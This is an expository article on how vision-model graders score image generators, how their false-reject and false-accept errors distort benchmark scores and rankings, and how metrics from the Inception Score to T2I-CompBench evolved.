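# Reliability of automated graders built from vision models

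## How vision models grade generated images, and how grader errors are counted

An image generator is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, and a video generator turns one into a short clip. Researchers compare generators by running each one on a fixed list of prompts, called a benchmark, and reporting the share of outputs that match their prompts. People can usually tell at a glance whether a picture matches, but a benchmark can produce a great many pictures. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on 4,800 prompts, with four images per prompt, for a total of 211,200 images. Human annotators labelled 600 images for the project, and other vision models scored all 211,200.

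An automated grader is a vision model, or a chain of vision models, that scores a generator's output. A benchmark score from such a grader depends on how good both the generator and the grader are, and the published number does not separate the two. To separate them, researchers treat human judgment as the truth. An image is right if most of its annotators say it matches the prompt, and the grader makes an error whenever its verdict differs from the majority's.

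### What each model returns

For example, a generator might be given the prompt "two red apples left of a cup" and correctly draw two red apples on a table with a glazed white cup to their right. The numbers below are invented, but they are the kind these models produce.

A detector returns a list of objects, each with a name, the pixel coordinates of a box around the object, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For this image the list might be apple 0.97, apple 0.93, cup 0.98 and apple 0.34, where the last entry is the reflection of an apple in the glaze. The list doesn't include "two" or "left of", so a programmer has to write rules for them. The counting rule drops entries below a chosen confidence and counts the rest. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves two apples, so the image passes, but a cut-off of 0.3 also counts the reflection, so a good image fails. Cut-offs vary widely in practice. Elfatairy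 and colleagues require a confidence of 0.03 to accept that an object is present and 0.5 to count it, while *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

To judge position, the rule compares the centres of the boxes. If the apples' centres lie 225 and 400 pixels from the left edge and the cup's lies at 740, both apples are left of the cup. For objects that are nearly in line, which are harder to judge, Elfatairy and colleagues use a dead zone in which the rule assigns no relation. An image in that zone fails a prompt for "left of" and passes one for "not left of". The programmer must also decide whether both apples have to be left of the cup or one is enough, because the prompt leaves this open.

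To check an object's colour, the grader needs a segmenter, which marks the exact pixels that belong to each object. A round apple fills only about 79% of the square box around it, so the grader paints the background pixels grey before it checks the colour. Older segmenters could name only the object types in their training data. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) takes any short noun phrase, such as "red apple", and returns a separate mask for every object that fits it.

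Graders often check colour with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers (a vector) and a text into another, and the closer the two vectors are in direction, the better the match. To read a colour, the grader compares the cut-out apple with "a photo of a red apple", "a photo of a green apple" and so on through a fixed set of colours, and takes the best match. This method always picks one colour, even for an apple that is half red and half green. Elfatairy and colleagues, who use a newer model of the same family, therefore accept the requested colour if its score is within 0.5 of the highest score.

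CLIP can also score the whole picture against the whole prompt. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, replaces any negative value with zero and multiplies by 2.5, because the observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4. A cosine of 0.32 thus becomes a CLIPScore of 0.80. The score has no built-in threshold for a correct image, so someone has to choose one. A worse problem is that CLIP can miss word order. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) notes that CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words", producing similar vectors for a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse. "A cup left of two red apples" could therefore score almost as well on this image as the correct prompt does.

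An optical character recognition (OCR) model returns the strings of text it finds in an image. For the apple picture, it returns an empty list or whatever text the generator happened to print on the cup, and no grading rule uses the result. If the prompt asked for a cup with the word "TEA" on it, the grader would compare the string the model read with "TEA". *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) does this with PaddleOCR for prompts that ask for texts of 3 to 53 characters.

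The most flexible component is a VQA (visual question-answering) model, which takes an image and a question and returns an answer with a probability. Lin and colleagues' whole-prompt grader asks one yes-or-no question, such as whether the figure shows "two red apples left of a cup", and uses the probability of "Yes", say 0.93, as the score. A decomposed grader instead asks several smaller questions (how many apples are there? is each of them red? are they left of the cup?). It may report the share of answers that came out as expected, or pass the image only if all of them did. An image with three apples that is otherwise correct scores two thirds under the first rule and fails under the second.

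### From errors to a reported score

A pass-or-fail grader can make two kinds of error. A false reject is an image that people judge right but the grader fails, and a false accept is an image that people judge wrong but the grader passes. The false-reject rate, m, is the share of right images that the grader fails, and the false-accept rate, a, is the share of wrong images that it passes.

Now let p be the true share of right images from some generator. Right images make up p of the total, and a fraction 1 − m of them pass. Wrong images make up 1 − p, and a fraction a of them pass. Adding the two gives the score that the benchmark reports:

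r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade text.

Suppose that a grader has m = 20% and a = 10%, and that it scores 1,000 images from each of two generators.

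| | Generator that is 40% right | Generator that is 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right images | 400 | 900 |
| False rejects | 80 | 180 |
| Wrong images | 600 | 100 |
| False accepts | 60 | 10 |
| Images that pass | 380 | 730 |
| Reported score | 38% | 73% |
| Error in the score | −2 points | −17 points |

The grader got 140 of the weaker generator's images wrong, but that generator's score is almost exact because the 60 false accepts nearly cancel the 80 false rejects. The better generator has 900 right images that the grader can falsely reject and only 100 wrong ones that it can falsely accept, so few of the errors cancel. Its score is therefore far less accurate, even though the grader's two error rates are the same. This is one way a grader that looked fine when generators were poor can mislead once they improve. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that the older GenEval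 reported scores up to 17.7 points below those given by people.

With these error rates the formula simplifies to r = 0.10 + 0.70p. A generator whose images were all correct would score 80%, and one whose images were all wrong would score 10%. The score is exact only where false rejects and false accepts balance, at p = a/(a + m), which is one third here. The score is too high below that point and too low above it. If m and a have been measured on images with human labels, solving for p gives p = (r − a)/(1 − m − a), which converts the 73% back to 0.63/0.70, or 90%. When m and a are large, the divisor 1 − m − a is small, so any error in measuring them has a larger effect on the result.

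### Measures of agreement, and what they hide

Papers rarely report m and a. They usually report raw agreement, the share of images on which the grader and people give the same verdict. In the invented example, it is 86% for the weaker generator and 81% for the better one. Raw agreement treats both kinds of error alike, so it cannot show whether the grader's score is too high or too low. It can also be high for a grader that always gives the more common verdict. A grader that passed every image would agree with people on 90% of the better generator's images, compared with 81% for the grader in the example.

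Chance-corrected agreement is meant to deal with this. The usual version, Cohen's kappa, takes the raw agreement and subtracts the agreement two raters would reach if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. It then divides the result by the largest value that difference could have. For the weaker generator, people pass 40% of images and the grader passes 38%. By chance, both would pass 0.40 × 0.38 of the images and both would fail 0.60 × 0.62, so they would agree on 52.4%. The raw agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524), or 0.71. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of zero, because its raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

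But kappa also depends on the share of images that are right. For the better generator, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.40, although m and a have not changed, because nearly all the images are right and chance agreement is therefore high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. They agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 and 26, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappas from two benchmarks therefore cannot be compared unless the benchmarks have similar shares of right images.

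Kappa can help distinguish graders that have nearly the same raw agreement with people on the same images. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generators that work from several reference images, compared graders with people on 5,924 yes-or-no decisions. Raw agreement was 85.3% for Gemini-3-Pro and 85.4% for GPT-5.4, but Gemini's kappa was slightly higher, at 0.64 against 0.62.

Some papers give precision and recall. Recall is 1 − m, where m is the false-reject rate. Precision is the share of passed images that are right, and it depends on p, the share of all images that are right, as well as on the grader. Elfatairy and colleagues report a recall of 85.0% and a precision of 79.2% for their chain of detector, segmenter and colour model, so the false-reject rate is 15%. Combined with their kappa of 0.72, these figures imply that about a third of the 600 images were right and that the false-accept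 rate was near 12%. This is lower than the 21% of passed images that were wrong, because the false-accept rate is a share of all wrong images. The strongest VQA model they tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a similar kappa of 0.74 but a different balance of errors, with false rejects at 18% and false accepts near 8%.

Elfatairy and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.66 for the annotators, lower than their chain's. This doesn't show that the chain is better than a person, because they compared each annotator with the other two but compared the chain with the majority of all three, which is a steadier target.

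Many graders return a score rather than a verdict. The usual measure for these graders is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen right image above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. For example, if a grader gives every wrong image between 0.70 and 0.80 and every right image between 0.90 and 0.99, its AUROC is 100%, even though its average score is far too high and a cut-off of 0.5 would pass every image.

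*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for the risk of heart disease that had almost equal AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, the second formula would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

Kamath and colleagues' grader, Soft-TIFA, runs a VQA model on one question per element of the prompt and averages the probabilities of the correct answers. It separates correct images from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC of 94.5% for whole prompts, but for all eight generators in the study its score is higher than the percentage of prompts that people judged fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6%, compared with 31.0% from people, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 5.2%, compared with 2.5%.

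Rank correlation can also miss a grader that scores everything too high. Spearman's correlation replaces scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that the grader and people order the same way, subtracts the number they order oppositely, and divides by a total. Spearman's correlation over the eight generators, calculated from Kamath and colleagues' published scores, is about 0.93, even though every score is too high. To catch this problem, *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports the average signed difference between grader and human scores alongside the correlation. The difference showed that its VQA-type grader was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text.

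Ties in the human labels can also lower a grader's correlation, and they are common because people often give only a yes or a no. If people mark five images right and five wrong, their labels order 25 of the 45 possible pairs and leave 20 tied. A grader that scored every right image above every wrong one, with no two scores equal, would get a tau of 0.56 in the version that divides by all 45 pairs and 0.75 in a common version that adjusts for ties, even though its ranking never contradicts the human labels. *Ties Matter* (2023), which deals with automatic metrics for machine translation, recommends reporting the share of pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly leaves tied. A correlation over thousands of images measures how well a grader ranks individual images, whereas one over eight generators measures how well it ranks the generators and is based on only eight points.

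### Chains of checks

Most graders that use a detector, and all decomposed ones, work in several steps, and the errors from each step accumulate. If three checks are each correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are correct in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With six checks, this falls to about 74%. The apple prompt can easily need six checks if the grader tests the count, the presence of the cup, and the colour and position of each apple.

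The rule for combining checks affects whether a grader tends to reject correct images or accept wrong ones. Suppose an image must pass three independent checks, each of which errs 5% of the time. The grader rejects 14% of correct images, because one error is enough to fail an image. It accepts 4.5% of images with one wrong element, because the check on that element must err while the other two do not. Strict rules therefore push a grader towards false rejects, especially on longer prompts, which need more checks.

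Real checks are not independent. If the detector misses an apple, the count is wrong, and there is no box from which to read that apple's colour or position. When errors fall on the same images, fewer images are graded wrongly than when the same number of errors is spread out. Three checks that are each 95% accurate are all correct on between 85% and 95% of images, depending on how much their errors overlap.

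Asking several small questions can still be more reliable than asking one big one. Elfatairy and colleagues tested both approaches on the same VQA models, and Qwen3-VL-32B's kappa rose from 0.48 with one question for the whole prompt to 0.74 with one question per element. On those prompts, many of which list things the image must not show, the gain from easier questions outweighed the loss from asking more of them.

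### When errors reverse a ranking

Many readers of a benchmark care less about the score than about which generator is ahead. If the grader has the same m and a for both generators, the difference between the reported scores is (1 − m − a) times the true difference. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as m and a together are below 100%. With m = 20% and a = 10%, generators that are truly right 80% and 75% of the time get reported scores of 66% and 62.5%. With 500 images from each, chance alone typically moves such a difference by about three points, so it can hide a real lead, but the grader's errors don't systematically reverse that lead.

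Grader errors can reverse a ranking when their rates differ between generators. Suppose the 80% generator favours loose watercolours, in which the detector often misses objects, while the 75% generator draws crisp photographs, on which the false-reject rate is only 5%. The first generator still scores 66%, but the second now scores 74%, so the better generator appears to trail by eight points when it truly leads by five. Grading more images would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

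Bhatnagar's study compares two ways of getting better pictures out of one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One draws 16 images per prompt and lets a VQA model pick the best. The other draws a single image from a copy of the generator that has had further training. People judged 70.4% of the picked images and 75.9% of the trained copy's images to be right. A second VQA model, acting as grader, gave 77.1% and 76.6%. The half-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the result is best read as the loss of the trained copy's lead, not a reversal. The grader passed 95.0% of the right images from both sources, but it also passed 34.7% of the wrong picked images and only 18.8% of the trained copy's wrong images. Bhatnagar offers the plausible explanation that when a VQA model picks a wrong image over 15 others, the image tends to be wrong in a way that such models overlook.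 A detector-based grader erred the other way on the same images. It passed 89.7% of the trained copy's right images and 78.9% of the right picked ones, and it gave the trained copy an overall lead of 10.8 points, compared with 5.5 in the human judgments.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal in text grading. Two language models graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because they were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in Gemma's output than in Qwen's. Running the formula backwards with a single pair of error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points. The formula holds for any generator with its own m and a, but using another generator's values can give wrong results.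 To find out whether the rates differ, someone has to label images from each generator by hand.

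## 2016 to 2021: classifiers and detectors score early image generators

Many image generators of 2016 took no prompt. They turned random numbers into pictures resembling their training photographs, so a grader only had to judge whether the pictures looked real. The usual design was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from photographs. Researchers could use human judges, but the verdicts depended on how the task was set up. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) found in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that annotators who got feedback on their mistakes learned to spot flaws and judged the pictures much more harshly.

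A classifier trained on photographs usually labels a new photograph with high confidence, so researchers assumed that a generated picture was realistic if the classifier labelled it confidently too. *Generative Image Modeling using Style and Structure Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Gupta, 2016) applied this idea to generated pictures of rooms. A scene classifier's top probability averaged 29.0% on the new generator's pictures and 25.6% on an older generator's. An object detector found 2.2 objects per picture from the new generator and 1.72 from the older one. People who compared 1,000 pairs judged the new generator's picture more realistic 71% of the time. *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) used a classifier in a similar way on black-and-white photographs that a model had coloured in.

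Using a classifier's ability to recognise an image as a measure of realism wrongly assumes that a recognisable image must look like a photograph. Photographs are recognisable, but so are other kinds of pictures, such as a cartoon of a dog.

### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues turned the idea into a single number. They used Inception, a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each generated image x, Inception returns p(y|x), a probability for every category y. Averaging these over all the images gives p(y), the generator's overall mix of categories. The score is

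IS = exp( average over images of Σ p(y|x) ln[ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

where the sum runs over the categories. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is large when the classifier is sure about each image but the labels differ from image to image.

Suppose there are only two categories, and a generator draws apples half the time and cups the other half. If the classifier is certain of every label, the score is 2, the maximum. If it is 90% sure each time, the score is 1.44. A generator that draws only apples scores 1 however good the apples are, because each image's probabilities equal the average across all images. With 1,000 categories, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000. The formula does not include the prompt, so the score does not measure whether an image matches it.

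As a check, Salimans and colleagues mixed equal numbers of real and generated images and asked online workers to tell them apart. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, but 71.4% when the researchers kept only the 1% of generated images with the highest Inception Scores. The researchers themselves could sort the unfiltered images with over 95% accuracy. They also warned that training a generator to raise the score directly would produce adversarial examples, images that make a classifier confident for reasons a person cannot see.

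Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, used repeated small pixel changes to raise Inception Scores far above those of real photographs. They started with an image of random noise and picked a category. They then calculated how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's probability for that category, and shifted every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that raised it. After 100 such steps they moved on to the next category, cycling through all 1,000. The classifier labeled each finished image with near certainty, and every category came up equally often. The formula rewards only these two properties, so the images scored 986.10. A second set, which began as the output of an ordinary GAN, scored 900.15 but looked no more natural than before. Real ImageNet photographs scored between 63 and 66 in the same paper.

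A toy example from Barratt and Sharma shows why the score favours such extremes. The real data are two overlapping groups of numbers centred on −1 and 1, and a classifier is most certain about numbers far from the boundary between them. The best-scoring generator would therefore produce infinitely large positive and negative numbers, and the real data would score lower.

Researchers were not presenting generators of noise as successes, but they used the score to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep. Barratt and Sharma argued that this selects for the same kind of image, only more slowly. They also found the score unreliable in ordinary use. Three versions of Inception with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet produced scores of 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2 for the same 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Differences that large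 could explain one generator's reported lead over another. CIFAR-10 was a common test for generators, but its categories do not match Inception's. "Milk can" was among the labels Inception assigned most often to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The FCN score

Some generators start from a label map, an image in which each pixel's value indicates what belongs there, such as road, car or building. A grader can use the map as an answer key. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) did this in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* to test pix2pix, their system for turning one kind of image into another. They trained a segmenter called a fully convolutional network (FCN) on real street photographs, ran it on the generated streets, and counted how often its label for a pixel matched the map. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017)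 used the same score, though it acknowledged that human judgment might be the gold standard for realism.

Unlike the Inception Score, the FCN score can detect when a realistic image shows the wrong thing. When Isola and colleagues trained a generator with a discriminator that never saw the label map, the generator drew almost the same street every time, and the segmenter's output matched the label map on only 22% of pixels. Their best generator reached 66%, but even real photographs reached only 80%. On a second measure, which averages accuracy across classes so that rare ones count as much as road, photographs scored 26% and the best generator 23%. These scores were close mostly because the segmenter recognised little in either.

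The score also disagreed with the researchers' visual judgments. A generator trained with a discriminator that judged patches 16 pixels wide produced visible tiling but scored 65%, while one trained with 70-pixel patches produced less tiling and scored 66%. When the discriminator judged the whole picture at once, the results scored 42%, although Isola and colleagues described them as visually similar to those from 70-pixel patches. The segmenter's low score may reflect a real fault that people missed. The paper doesn't show whether it does, because its human tests covered maps, aerial photographs and colouring but not the street scenes.

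### R-precision and a generator fitted to its grader

Generators that worked from captions needed a test of whether the image matched the caption. *AttnGAN* (2017), the paper on a generator of the same name, proposed R-precision. The grader takes a generated image, its caption and 99 captions drawn at random. A pair of encoders compares the image with each caption, much as CLIP does. The image passes if its own caption is the closest of the 100, which would happen 1% of the time by chance.

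The encoders came from an image-text matching model that the researchers also used to train AttnGAN. During training, the generator received a penalty whenever this model scored its image as closer to other captions than to the right one. On a dataset of birds, R-precision was 10.4% without the matching model, 16.6% with the penalty at its lowest weight, and 63.9% at 100 times that weight. Some of that rise was probably genuine, since the penalty teaches a generator to follow captions. The Inception Score rose only from 3.98 to 4.29, but it ignores captions, so it could not be used to determine how much of the rise in R-precision was genuine.

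Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, calculated R-precision for real photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The photographs scored 68.6%. All eight generators in the comparison scored higher, up to 91.9% for DM-GAN, even though their images were easy to tell apart from photographs.

Hinz and colleagues suggested that the generators had overfitted to the measure, because the same encoders supplied both the training penalty and the score. They noticed that generators matched the background to a single word, making pictures very white for "snow" and very blue for "beach". Few of the 99 random captions mention snow, so a blank white image could pass. A real photograph may score lower because a skier hides much of the snow. Their own generator, OP-GAN, provides good evidence for this.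 It draws objects through a separate part of the network. With that part switched off, it produced little but background, yet those pictures still averaged 72.7%, higher than the photographs.

*Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports another sign of overfitting. Its generator, Obj-GAN, was trained for ten more rounds with 64 images per batch instead of 16. R-precision rose from 86.2% to 91.1%, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, barely changed. The paper attributes this to larger batches giving the matching penalty more influence. The penalty compares each image's caption with the others in its batch, so the generator was trained on nearly the same task that R-precision tests. This was an early case of a generator fitted to its grader, years before reinforcement learning made reward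 hacking a familiar problem for image generators.

### Semantic Object Accuracy

Hinz and colleagues proposed a grader that was not used to train the generator. Their metric, Semantic Object Accuracy (SOA), uses YOLOv3, a detector that recognizes the COCO dataset's 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they searched COCO's captions for matching words, such as "dog" or "pup", and generated three images per caption. An image passes if YOLOv3 detects the object anywhere in it. Extra objects don't count against the image, because a caption rarely lists everything in a scene.

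The result comes in two forms. SOA-I is the share of all images that pass, and SOA-C is the average of the shares for each kind of object. If a detector found the dog in 80 of 100 dog images and the toaster in 1 of 10 toaster images, SOA-I would be 74% and SOA-C 45%.

To compare the scores with human judgment, Hinz and colleagues asked 200 people which of five images, each from a different generator, best fitted a caption. They collected 10,000 choices over 5,000 captions.

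| | Chosen as best by people | SOA-C | SOA-I | R-precision | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP-GAN | 25.2% | 35.9% | 50.5% | 89.0% | 27.9 |
| DM-GAN | 22.4% | 33.4% | 48.0% | 91.9% | 32.3 |
| Obj-GAN | 21.0% | 27.1% | 41.2% | 87.8% | 24.1 |
| AttnGAN | 16.8% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 83.8% | 23.6 |
| AttnGAN-OP | 14.7% | 25.5% | 40.5% | 82.4% | 24.8 |
| Real photographs | not tested | 75.0% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 34.9 |

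SOA-C ranked the five generators in the same order as people did, and SOA-I swapped only the last two. R-precision swapped only the first two, so it ranked the generators as well as SOA-I did, but it scored all of them above real photographs. With only five generators, a difference of one swap is weak evidence that one metric is better. The better argument for SOA is that it scored real photographs far above the generators. Hinz and colleagues also counted FID among the best predictors of human choice, although in their own figures FID ranked Obj-GAN last and people ranked it third.

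The study collected judgments of which image was best, not whether the object was present, so it gives no false-reject or false-accept rate for YOLOv3. Both kinds of error clearly occurred. The keyword search treated a caption about a parking meter "decorated with cat art" as calling for a cat, and one about a truck with a flat bed trailer as calling for a bed, so a faithful image of either could fail. Such captions, along with objects that YOLOv3 missed, help explain why a quarter of the real photographs failed when averaged across classes.

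False accepts were the more serious problem. YOLOv3 relied more on texture than on shape, and the generators were good at texture, so a blob with black and white stripes but no snout or legs could pass as a zebra. Hinz and colleagues wrote that most of the objects in a sample they inspected were not clearly recognisable to people, even where YOLOv3 had found them. They warned readers not to take a detection rate of 80% to mean that 80% of the objects looked real. Because of the reliance on texture, a generator could raise its score on objects with distinctive surfaces, such as zebras, giraffes and pizzas, without learning to draw their outlines.

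### Detector scores for layouts

Layout-to-image generators take a set of named boxes and must draw each object inside its box. *Image Generation from Layout* (2018) cropped the objects from generated images and tested them with a classifier trained on crops from real photographs. The Classification Accuracy Score is instead the accuracy on real objects of a classifier trained on generated ones. If a generator draws zebras without legs, for example, the classifier should do poorly on real zebras. Later papers, including *LayoutDiffuse* (2023), report the YOLO score, which is computed by running a detector on the whole image and comparing the detected boxes with the requested ones.

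The usual way to compare two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. An average IoU can mislead if the grader leaves out objects it failed to find. In Hinz and colleagues' study, Obj-GAN's images had an average IoU of 0.60 and real photographs 0.57, but those averages covered only the images in which YOLOv3 found the object, which were 41% of Obj-GAN's images and 81% of the photographs. *Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (2026) still scores placement by the IoU of a detector's most confident box, but its detector accepts object names outside a fixed list.

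### Recognition as a test by 2021

Hinz and colleagues expected that generators would struggle to overfit to SOA because the detector was outside the training loop. By December 2021, that protection had failed in at least one case. Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021), in *TISE*, reported that the generator CPGAN outscored real photographs on both forms of SOA with plainly unrealistic pictures. CPGAN's code used the same pretrained YOLOv3 detector that is used to compute SOA. When Dinh and colleagues graded with a different detector, Mask R-CNN, the anomaly shrank. They also recalculated R-precision with CLIP instead of the encoders from AttnGAN's training, and real photographs moved well ahead of the generators. This fits the overfitting explanation, but CLIP was also trained on far more data than the old encoders, so the swap changed the grader's quality as well as its independence.

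The Inception Score had a similar flaw. Dinh and colleagues built a generator of unrealistic birds that scored 5.12, higher than all eight serious generators they tested, the best of which scored 4.78. They traced the problem to the classifier, whose confidence was too low for its accuracy, and corrected its probabilities. The bad generator then fell below most of the others but still outscored two.

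Dinh and colleagues continued to use recognition models, but recommended using several scores together, with graders that had played no part in building the generator. They treated any score on which generated pictures beat photographs as suspect. They also added separate tests for the number of objects and their relative positions, because detecting a dog somewhere in a picture does not show that the picture matches a caption asking for three dogs, or for one behind a fence.

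## 2022 and 2023: object detectors check whether an image matches its prompt

In 2022 CLIPScore was a common way to check whether a picture matched its prompt, but the score hardly changes when the prompt is altered to mean the opposite. In *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) had eight generators draw pictures for 25,280 prompts such as "a fork to the left of a carrot". They computed each picture's CLIPScore against its own prompt and again against a prompt with the relation reversed. DALL-E 2's pictures averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reversing the prompts lowered the average by 0.0018, the largest drop for any of the eight. Even a perfect grader's average would have fallen only moderately, because many of the pictures already showed the wrong relation, but a drop of 0.0018 is too small to be useful.

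Colours cause the same trouble. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP computer-generated pictures of two objects, each with a correct caption ("an orange square and a blue triangle") and a caption with the colours swapped. CLIP scored the correct caption higher 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the set of pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a simple classifier trained only on CLIP's image vectors named the colour of a given object correctly in at least 95% of new pictures, and one trained on the text vectors did so in at least 99%. Each vector therefore contains the pairing of colours and objects, but the cosine between the two vectors reflects almost none of it.

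CLIP-type models struggle with counts and positions partly because of the captions they learn from. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), caption writers count small numbers of objects but use "several" or "a group of" for larger ones. They also prefer "next to" over "left" and "right", which are ambiguous without a stated viewpoint. CLIP-type models were weakest on the numbers and relations that captions leave out. A stronger CLIP model isn't necessarily a better grader. Ghosh and colleagues compared four CLIP models as graders, and the one most accurate at recognising ImageNet photographs agreed with people least. In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024) got better results on prompts with swapped attributes by training a separate model to predict the attributes of each named object.

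A detector avoids these problems by handling objects one at a time.

### DALL-Eval, VISOR and T2I-CompBench

Semantic Object Accuracy had used a detector only to check that an object appeared in the image. In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) also checked counts and positions. They used a 3D simulator to render scenes from 15 kinds of object, with each scene containing either one to four objects of one kind or two objects in a stated relation (above, below, left or right). They trained the detector, DETR, on these scenes because they found it more reliable when trained on the kind of picture it would grade. They also trained the image generators further on the same scenes.

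On rendered scenes not used in its training, DETR passed 97.8% of those with correct counts and 96.2% of those with correct positions. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the scenes so they no longer matched their prompts, it passed 1.7% and 0.3%, respectively. These error rates are very low, but the test pictures came from the same simulator as the training pictures. One human expert therefore judged 50 images per skill from each of three generators to check DETR on generated pictures.

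| Share of images passed | Counting: expert | Counting: DETR | Position: expert | Position: DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 64% | 54% | 64% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48% | 44% | 16% | 4% |
| DALL-E Small | 42% | 34% | 4% | 0% |

DETR and the expert ranked the three generators in the same order, but DETR graded counting more strictly for all of them. Cho and colleagues published only these totals, which don't show how often the two disagreed about individual images. The extra training also limits the results, because the scores are for retrained generators drawing 15 kinds of simulated object, not the generators people were using.

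Gokhale and colleagues tested image generators without modifying them. Their metric, VISOR, uses OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts any object name, with a confidence cut-off of 0.1. An image passes if the detector finds both objects and the centres of their boxes are in the requested order. DALL-E 2 did best, with both objects present in 63.9% of its images and the right relation in 37.9%, so the relation was right in 59.3% of the images that had both objects. Random placement would give 50%.

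For the human check, three workers judged each of 1,000 images from each of four generators. The workers and the detector agreed on whether both objects were present in 73% to 80% of images, and on the final verdict in 77% to 89%. The second range is higher mainly because so many images were plainly wrong. VISOR passed only 12.2% of images from the generator CogView2 and agreed with people on 88.5% of all CogView2 images, so a grader that failed every image would have agreed with people on at least 76%. Agreement on the final verdict was lowest for the best generator, DALL-E 2.

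Some of the disagreement probably came from merged objects, such as an animal that appears as a pattern on another object. People reported merged objects in 32.5% of DALL-E 2's images. If the detector boxes both, the rule assigns an order to two things that a person sees as one. VISOR's ranking of the generators did stay the same when Gokhale and colleagues replaced OWL-ViT with DETR. *InfSplign* (2025) still used the metric three years later.

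T2I-CompBench (2023) uses different graders for different kinds of prompt. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes the extended version, which has 8,000 prompts. For "left of", the grader uses a detector called UniDet to locate both objects. The first object's centre must be further left than the second's, the horizontal gap between them must be larger than the vertical one, and the overlap between their boxes, measured as IoU, must be below 0.1. For "in front of" and "behind", the grader also uses a model that estimates depth.

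Images can earn partial credit on prompts that specify counts. For the prompt "one pear and three knives", an image with one pear and four knives gets a quarter of a point for each kind of object present and another quarter for the correct number of pears, for a total of 0.75.

The grader uses a VQA model called BLIP instead of a detector to check colours, shapes and textures. For "a green bench and a red car", it runs BLIP on the questions "a green bench?" and "a red car?" and multiplies the two probabilities of "yes". For complex prompts, which mix several requirements, it averages the BLIP score, the UniDet score and CLIPScore.

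Huang and colleagues had three workers rate images from 1 to 5 and calculated Kendall's tau between the ratings and each grader's scores.

| Kind of prompt | Chosen grader | Its tau | CLIPScore's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | BLIP | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Texture | BLIP | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Shape | BLIP | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Left, right, top, bottom, near | UniDet | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| In front, behind, hidden | UniDet and depth | 0.31 | 0.22 |
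| Counting | UniDet | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Complex prompts | Average of three | 0.28 | 0.07 |

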